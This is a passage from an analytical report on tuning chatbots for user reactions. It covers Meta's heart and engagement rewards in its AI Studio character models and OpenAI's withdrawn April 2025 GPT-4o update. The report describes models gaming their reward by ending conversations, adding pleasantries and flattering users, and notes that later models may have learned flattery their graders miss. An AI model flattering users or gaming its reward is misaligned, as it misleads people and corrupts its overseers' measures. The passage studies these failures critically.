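### More hearts or better answers

The A/B test is good evidence that the aggressive version caused a higher share of messages to get hearts. It's weaker evidence that users gave more hearts overall, because the researchers counted hearts per prompt. Suppose each user gives one heart at the end of a ten-message conversation. If the model ends the conversation after eight messages, the heart rate rises by 25%, although nobody gave an extra heart. The tuned versions did tend to close conversations, and the paper doesn't report hearts per user or conversation length.

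The test also doesn't show that the answers were better. The heart was both the training target and the measure of success, so a higher rate of hearts mainly shows that the training worked. When someone is chatting for company, a warmer reply may well be better. But because P[Love] was poor at recognising factual errors, Han and colleagues thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

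The retention figures don't help much either, even if hearts do cause people to stay. A 10-point rise in the heart rate is associated with an 8% increase in the odds of retention, but the aggressive version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. At that rate, the odds would rise by about 0.02%. If 30% of users would stay anyway, four or five more in every 100,000 would stay.

Han and colleagues suggest controlling the farewells by rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. The model would then still be rewarded for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to gibberish. They did not test this, and it would depend on how reliably the helpfulness model gives bad answers low scores. In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), later judged models of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation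 by online reinforcement learning.

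## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions and one failed update

Nie and colleagues reached that judgement while working on AI Studio, a Meta product in which people create chatbot characters and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The creator chooses a name, a personality and a tone, and a language model writes the character's replies. One example in Meta's announcement (Meta, 2024) was a character by the chef Marc Murphy that gives tips on local dining customs. The team built fifteen versions of the underlying model between March 2024 and March 2025, seven of them before the public launch on 29 July 2024.

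### From user traffic to the next version

The team's stated goal is engagement. Engagement is a statistic about what many users do over a week, so no training method can optimise it directly. The team instead trains reward models as stand-ins.

Each cycle begins with conversations that users had with the current version. Software filters out unsafe conversations and personal information, drops near-duplicates, and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Annotators either read these conversations and judge the last answer, or chat with a character themselves and judge each answer as it arrives. They pick the more engaging of two answers, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.

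The team trains two Bradley-Terry preference models on the annotators' choices. The pointwise model scores one answer at a time, and its scores guide the tuning. The pairwise model compares two answers and picks one, which gives the team a second check in evaluation. Separate, mostly smaller models predict whether users will continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback.

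For each recent prompt, a candidate model writes several answers, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set if it clears a fixed threshold. This is best-of-N with a minimum score, known as rejection sampling. Supervised tuning of Llama 3.1 70B uses the selected answers as demonstrations, together with safety data and general-purpose examples. A small round of DPO addresses urgent safety and style problems.

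The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The team first used an online form of DPO and later a variant of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. In an A/B test against online DPO, the GRPO variant raised engagement breadth, one of the team's two main measures, by 1.5%. Training includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but that reference is a moving average of earlier checkpoints. Since the reference follows the model as it changes, the penalty probably limits the total change less than it would with a fixed reference.

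Versions that pass the offline checks go to an A/B test. The team typically gives 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compares the two groups over seven days.

### Breadth and depth

The two measures of success are engagement breadth and engagement depth. With *n* users in a group and *S*ᵢ as the total engagement of user *i* during the week, they are roughly:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ engaged}}{\text{days in the test}}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

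A user who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. Users who never chat contribute zero to breadth and are excluded from depth. Nie and colleagues don't define *S*ᵢ exactly, though an appendix mentions total messages sent.

Depth is an average over active users only, so it can fall even when nobody chats less. Suppose 400 people send 20 messages each. If a new version keeps all of them and attracts 40 more who send five each, the total rises from 8,000 to 8,200, but depth drops from 20 to 18.6. A version that drove away occasional users would raise depth, so a developer has to read the two measures together.

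The table covers the eight versions after the launch, with approximate 95% margins. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's for the same prompt. "Internal" conversations come from data vendors, researchers and content specialists who test the characters for Meta.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) |
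|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| 9 | +1.73 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| 10 | +2.09 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11 | +4.47 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
| 13 | +2.12 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| 15 | +0.41 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

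Nie and colleagues claim that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Their figures show six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by more than the margin of error.

Some of the gains also came from images rather than better tuning. Version 9 introduced images on request, and the team credits that feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth. In version 10, the model began adding images without being asked, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that release.

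### Version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, 70.7%. In the live test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. The drop was small, and its margin of error only just excludes zero. The more striking result is how far version 12 fell short of what its win rate predicted. Versions 11 and 14, which had the next-highest win rates on user traffic, produced the two largest gains in breadth. That win rate was a good guide to breadth for the other seven versions, which rank in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

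The win rate on internal traffic, meanwhile, had fallen to 43.7%. In a caption, Nie and colleagues attribute these figures to two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and one on users' conversations. Elsewhere they describe them only as win rates on the two kinds of traffic. They conclude that training had pushed version 12 towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

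The divergence was a warning because a real improvement should normally raise both scores. Each reward model makes errors specific to its own training data. When training produces a kind of answer that one model overrates, that model's score rises, but the other's won't necessarily rise too. In the laboratory experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold score exposed such errors. No live product has a gold score, but a second reward model is an easy partial substitute.

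The substitute works only if the two models make different errors. The pairwise model, trained on the same preference data as the pointwise one, also favoured version 12 on user traffic, in 66.8% of comparisons. Using a model with a different design was evidently not enough to reveal the problem, but using conversations from a different source did reveal it.

A gap between the scores can also be harmless. Professional testers may want different things from a character than its users do, so a version could get worse for the testers and better for the users. Version 14 had a gap of 11 points and still did very well. Meta needed the live test to establish that version 12 had failed with users too.

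### The 65% limit

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and to treat a wide gap between the internal and user scores as a warning sign. The limit works a little like stopping training early, since a version that wins by a large margin probably differs a lot from the old one.

The 65% limit has little support. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but their table puts version 14 at 68.1%. Version 11 also exceeded it, at 66.5%. Enforcing 65% as a hard stop would have blocked the two versions with the largest gains in breadth. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues give the limit as 70%, which fits all eight cases, but less than three points separate the version with the largest gain in breadth from the one clear failure.

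The gap between the scores separates version 12 more cleanly, at 27 points against 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the rest. But with only one failure among eight versions, it's easy to find a rule that singles it out. Both rules seem more useful for choosing which versions to inspect closely than for judging them automatically.

According to the main text, emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and the team responded by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. The appendix shows no spike. In its figures, 15.9% and 16.7% of answers in those versions contained an emoji, down from 22.7% in version 8. The two sets of figures may come from different prompts, but as published, they don't establish that emojis contributed much to the failure.

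### Four problems with models of user reactions

In a small study, the models that predict thumbs-up and continued chats mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using these models as a direct reward in online reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases that training could exploit.

One is delayed feedback. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it later to the concrete answer. The reward model then learns to score long answers above questions. If the candle-seller's chatbot asked whether the rent covered the whole building, she would probably reply without giving a thumbs-up, and the question would count against the model even though it made a good answer possible.

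Thumbs also cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and good wishes. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to flattery and pleasantries, much as the one trained on hearts did to farewells.

Another bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between topics, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the topic alone, regardless of the answer's quality. The last bias is the confounding that also affected Meta's hearts, where a user's good mood from earlier turns makes a positive reaction to the latest answer more likely.

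In theory, these last two should do no harm when training compares answers to the same prompt, because a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. But they do harm if the model can imitate the favoured context, for instance by answering a practical request in a romantic tone. They also matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. The team's preference model gave lower scores to longer conversations, so when the team picked the lowest-scoring prompts as the "difficult" ones, it got four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. The team now prefers prompts on which the scores of several sampled answers vary widely.

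Nie and colleagues do not make clear how much version 12 relied on reaction models. They cite "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for keeping such models out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12 had used them there. But their fuller account of the failure mentions only a reward model that overfitted to user traffic, and the win rates there come from preference models trained on annotators' choices. They also describe the reward as a combination of both kinds of score, with the preference model as the main part, but give no weights. If annotators' choices supplied nearly all of the reward, version 12 is a case of over-optimising annotators' judgements and poor evidence about users' thumbs ratings.

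The team still uses reaction models, but only as extra scores when it ranks candidate answers in rejection sampling. This limits how far a single round of training can push the model toward answers that those scores favor. With eight candidates per prompt, best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of only about 1.2, and the developer can read the selected answers before training on them. But the next round's candidates come from models that have already learned from the last selection, so a mild preference for pleasantries could still build up over several versions.

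### Reward models go out of date

A reward model that works well today may be almost useless on next month's conversations. The team collected preference data in batches and tested each reward model on earlier and later batches. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that annotators had preferred in interactive chats. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
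|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On the next batch, accuracy was between 50% and 55%. Adding that batch to the training data brought accuracy on it back above 60%, and accuracy on older batches never fell by more than about two points. When annotators judged finished conversations instead of chatting themselves, accuracy on later batches was a little higher, at 56–62%.

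Noise in the annotators' choices explains some of the low figures but not the September model's drop in October. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. A pointwise reward model scored about 59% against a single randomly chosen annotator without training on this data and at best 60% with it, so the training seemed to make little difference. But on pairs where all three annotators agreed, the training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A developer who checks a reward model against single opinions may therefore miss a real improvement. The September model, however, scored 60.8% on September's chats with labels of the same kind, so noise can't explain its fall to 50.3% in October.

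Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results on later chats to shifts in the data, because a conversation depends on how the chatbot behaves. This complicates reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to score answers from a model newer than any in its training data. Most versions still improved engagement, so the reward models presumably did better on the wider differences between sampled answers than on the close pairs that annotators saw.

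Recent prompts also helped. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Access to recent prompts gives a live product an advantage over a fixed set of annotated conversations, even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are never used as a reward.

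### Emojis that the scorer could not see

The team suspected that some stylistic habits came from the prompts and not from the reward. To test this, they removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the spread of emojis to the language model copying the style of the conversation so far, since earlier turns in the training prompts contained emojis. The reward model may also have given higher scores to an excited tone, which tends to include emojis. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't stop it from spreading.

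The team therefore cleans the prompts and counts such features at every stage. A feature can be yes-or-no, such as whether an answer contains "I feel like", or a number, such as the answer's length. Software compares how common each feature is in chosen and rejected answers, and in candidates that rejection sampling accepts and discards. It also measures the features in the model's output after supervised tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which shows when a habit appeared. If "OMG" appeared in 20% of chosen answers and 8% of rejected ones, for example, the team could rebalance the data before training amplified the difference.

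This monitoring caught several failures. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%, and the team says it cut such phrases by 60%. A reward model had also learned to favour English answers to users who wrote in Hindi, which the team corrected with extra preference pairs. Software can only count features that someone has thought of, and a subtle habit of agreeing with the user is much harder to count than an emoji.

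### Benchmark losses before the launch

Version 7 scored lower than Llama 3 70B, the team's baseline, on all eight benchmarks in Nie and colleagues' table. The table in this report shows five of them, along with later results from version 14.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
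| GPQA, graduate-level science | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP, short programming tasks | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

Version 7 dates from a week before the public launch, so training on the public's reactions can't have caused its losses. Tuning the model to play characters was apparently enough to cause them. The losses also don't show steady forgetting, because the MATH score was 35.4% in version 2 and rose with almost every release.

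After the launch, knowledge and mathematics scores recovered further, while the MBPP score fell. Live traffic did not necessarily cause that decline, since MBPP had already dipped to 54.8% in version 5 and then recovered. A loss in programming ability may be acceptable for a character that recommends restaurants, but a developer who reuses the model for other work needs to know about it.

### Engagement and the user's interest

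Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of well-being. They describe safety filters, human review and adversarial testing before release, but their results table for all fifteen versions has no row for safety violations. They didn't ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time, or follow anyone beyond each week-long test.

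The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and answers became less preachy and more cooperative. These changes could mean that the characters became kinder and stopped lecturing people, or that they became more sycophantic. Nothing in the published evaluation distinguishes the two.

The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, a clear success by the team's own standard. But a model that stays in character more reliably might well invent credentials more often. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* links to an earlier investigation in which user-made therapist characters made up licence numbers when asked for credentials.

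Outside critics have focused more on the chatbots and Meta's incentives than on the technical report. A contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* argues that profiting from time spent with companions creates "dangerous incentives to craft addictive products". The contributor also accepts that companions can be valuable, but thinks time spent is probably a key sign of unhealthy use. If so, a rise in depth might be a warning. The newsletter After Babel goes further, describing Meta's companions as systems built to maximise session length. Nie and colleagues confirm that engagement was the goal, though they report active days and total engagement, not session length.

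We can't tell from an average whether the critics are right. Suppose 100 active users send 20 messages each in a week, and depth then rises by 19.4%, as it did with version 13, adding 388 messages. Everyone might be sending about four more, or five people might be sending nearly 80 more each. The second case would be much more worrying, but the published figures are consistent with both.

Meta has responded to criticism of its chatbots, but not on this point. In a statement that 404 Media quotes, the company says it has taken further measures against people who spend hours "manipulating our products into extreme use cases". In January 2026, Meta updated *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) to announce that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, which it presented as a better experience. Fortune (2026) notes that the announcement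 came days before a trial in New Mexico over allegations that Meta's platform had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. The pause doesn't show that tuning for engagement had harmed anyone, and it left adults' access unchanged.

Researchers can ask users about such harms directly. Bhat analysed an anonymous survey of 344 users of Character.AI, a rival product, and found reports of addictive use and of chatbots replacing other emotional support. Such a survey can't establish how common these problems are or whether the chatbot caused them. If Meta asked similar questions of both groups in its A/B tests, it could find out whether a version that people use more also leaves more of them feeling unable to stop.

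## ChatGPT in April 2025: the update that was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI tried a new version of ChatGPT on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. One of the changes in this version was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has published far less detail about this reward than Meta did about hearts, so the evidence is mostly the company's explanations and what employees told reporters.

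### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. System prompts are quick to edit, but OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that they affect answers less than training does. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

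The best press account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that ChatGPT told users they were geniuses. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

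OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company treats this as a safety problem, partly because many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

The withdrawn update should not be blamed for everything that went wrong with ChatGPT that year. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. But the article describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, and the update was live for less than a week.

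The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before.

A developer who compares each new version only with the last one can miss a gradual rise in flattery. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If each had raised the share of flattering answers by three percentage points, each comparison would have shown only a small change, but the total rise would have been fifteen points.

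### What changed in training

OpenAI gave two explanations in the same week. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had tried to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, published on 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update made several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

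The company calls this an early assessment. It says that each change may have contributed and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. It doesn't say what the primary reward signal was, how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, or how memory or newer data could weaken a reward. Memory and newer data may have led to conversations unlike those on which the primary reward had been reliable.

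Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, writing that teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of the update and found that the "culprit" was training that put too much weight on exchanges users liked. They do not attribute this account to a particular person. It fits OpenAI's first explanation better than its second, in which thumbs ratings are one of several causes.

OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and comparing how much each version flatters. Neither explanation mentions such a comparison. The thumbs reward is a plausible main cause because we know why it would favour flattery, but the published evidence doesn't show how much of the shift it caused.

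It's also unclear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. In its first explanation, OpenAI says it teaches models to apply its principles using signals such as thumbs ratings, as though this were routine. In the second, it calls the reward based on these ratings an addition. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the second explanation, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

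OpenAI says the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is probably true when a table is broken or a request is misunderstood. But training only on thumbs-down ratings would not remove the bias, because a user may also press thumbs-down after reading that her business plan is weak.

### How changes that pass alone can fail together

OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. The KL-penalised objective from earlier sections shows how such changes can still produce a bad model together, even if none affects how the others work.

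Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model flatters the candle-seller 10% of the time. The primary reward scores the frank answer 0.10 higher than the flattering one, and β is 0.05. The developer then considers three changes, each shifting the score by 0.06 in favour of flattery.

| Changes included | Score advantage of the frank answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.5% |
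| One | 0.04 | 4.8% |
| Two | −0.02 | 14% |
| Three | −0.08 | 35% |

A developer who tests each of the three changes alone sees flattery rise by about three points and remain rarer than in the starting model. If each change also improves something else, all three look worth having. The separate increases add up to about ten points, but combining the changes raises flattery by 34 points. This happens because the shifts in score add up, so each change multiplies the odds of flattery by about 3.3.

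Some changes may also worsen each other's effects. ChatGPT's memory can supply notes about users like those the model learned to exploit in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and a reward based on thumbs ratings can favour answers that exploit them. Testing either one alone could miss this combined effect. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect, so it is only a conjecture that the two interacted in the April update.

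A developer only has to test the combination of changes it plans to release. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. OpenAI tested its planned combination by merging the changes into one model and putting that model through its usual review, which had no measure of sycophancy.

### The review

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
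|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Expert testing | Staff talking to the model and judging how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
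| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the review |

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were astonished, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

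The A/B test could not fill this gap. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, picked the few that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on users. The version that became the April update was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

Choosing the model version that users like most is a further round of optimisation for their reactions. It works like best-of-N sampling, but selects among whole models instead of single answers. This could have favoured the most flattering candidate even if training had not used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

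The good result was also weak evidence that the new model was better, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train it and to help judge it, as Meta did with hearts. Daily return is a different measure, but flattery can raise that too, as the experiments on quarrels suggested. In a month-long study of 981 people, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it's a reason to check further before treating a higher return rate as a benefit.

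### What the expert testers noticed

OpenAI calls its hands-on tests "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, and part of their job is to notice what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. According to OpenAI, some of them said the April model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

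The Times gives a more specific account of the warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and staff can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result. But the difference affects how we judge the decision to launch, because launching despite a vague feeling is easier to defend than launching despite a fault that the company's own rules discourage.

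OpenAI says it launched HH because users who tried it had responded well, and that launching it was "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company. They also mention that OpenAI needed revenue to justify its valuation, but that doesn't show that anyone launched HH for this reason.

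The decision might have looked reasonable, since OpenAI was weighing figures from many users against the impressions of a few employees. If testers find most new versions a bit odd at first, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they object to an update that turns out fine.

But the two kinds of evidence didn't really conflict, because flattery would explain both. The A/B test indicated that people liked the answers, and the testers thought something was wrong with how the model was winning people over. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

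People in the A/B test had liked HH, but the public complained about it after the launch, so the reaction seemed to reverse. The Times attributes the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not be typical. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that average ratings fell. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, or perhaps most users still liked HH while a minority objected loudly. In the second case, averaging thumbs ratings would not have led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

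### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only imperfect measurements or testers' judgement and an A/B test looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, would give hands-on testing more weight, and would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It would publish known limitations even for subtle updates.

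These promises address the review. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and let users choose between personalities.

The usefulness of OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction depends on what the company measures. HH did well on daily return, so rewarding that would probably have made matters worse. Asking the candle-seller a year later whether the advice had been good would be much more informative, but few products could collect such answers often enough to train on them.

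Letting users choose a personality can help those who want a different tone, but it doesn't settle how a deliberately warm and supportive chatbot should answer someone with a bad business plan. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI first published figures for this sycophancy problem with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the fast model's answers contained 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying users.

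These A/B tests were a clear improvement on the April one because they checked what the model wrote as well as how users reacted. However, OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score, and doesn't say whether the same grader produced the published figures. If it did, some of the reported improvement could be flattery that the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, similarly argues that training against visible sycophancy teaches a model to hide it better, but still calls the shift to subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term.

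Later releases are harder to compare because OpenAI gives no sycophancy score in the system cards for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.3 Instant, or in the safety section of the card for GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant was the model for everyday chats until OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced its replacement in August 2026. The company may still measure sycophancy internally, but it instead publishes results on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It created its test set for emotional reliance in October 2025, as part of the work with more than 170 mental health experts that its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes.

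| Release | Published measure | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy | Down 64% on fixed prompts and 69–75% with live users |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse on fixed prompts, and possibly with live users |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | Worse in offline tests, with no increase in bad answers seen live |
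| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance | No significant change in simulated chats, and no increase in bad answers seen live |

Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can praise a hopeless business plan without making users attached to the model. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether everyday flattery has returned since GPT-5.

The tests have improved. OpenAI began using simulated users for its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). These users respond to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually over many turns.

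OpenAI also looks for harmful answers during A/B tests, but such answers are rare and the tests are small. It warns in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that the results have wide error bars. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, so a test group of 100,000 people would include only about 70 such users.

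OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite the possible rise in emotional reliance, noting that the model still did better than the August 2025 version. The release doesn't clearly break OpenAI's promise to block launches, since the measured change was small and the live result was uncertain. But a developer who accepts a slight decline each time because an older version was worse can lose the original gain over a few releases.

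In offline tests, GPT-5.3 Instant gave more unsafe answers about self-harm than its predecessor, but OpenAI saw no such increase with live users. The company released the model and said it would investigate the difference. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a warning, but this time those results concerned the safety of the answers instead of their popularity.

### Independent tests

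Other researchers have found improvements, mainly in conversations with people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

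Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes two tests of newer models. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

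These results make it less likely that OpenAI's models merely learned to satisfy the company's own graders. They are weaker evidence about ordinary flattery, since a model can learn to challenge a delusion and still overpraise a business plan. Some users still complain about such flattery. A journalist's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested that these users were exaggerating, but five tests are too few to be sure.

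### User feedback after the rollback

OpenAI still trains part of ChatGPT on product signals. GPT-5 came with a router, software that selects which model answers a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and whether answers are correct. The router can't learn to write flattery, but it could learn to favour whichever model flatters more. In the training sections of its cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it uses information from users, but it doesn't say whether thumbs ratings still serve as a reward for the language model.

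Feedback can also help developers build tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports errors on conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Using complaints to build tests is safer than using thumbs ratings as a reward, because a complaint identifies a difficult prompt without determining which new answer is best. But complaints can't reveal mistakes that users never notice, such as a made-up growth rate for the candle market.

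Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also took recent conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counted policy violations and signs of deception. The company warns that these estimates are sometimes biased, but the method lets a developer see how a new model responds to real prompts before release. Staff could count flattering answers in the same way.

OpenAI is still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. By December 2025, users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", as OpenAI had promised in April.

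### Whether behaviour now blocks a launch

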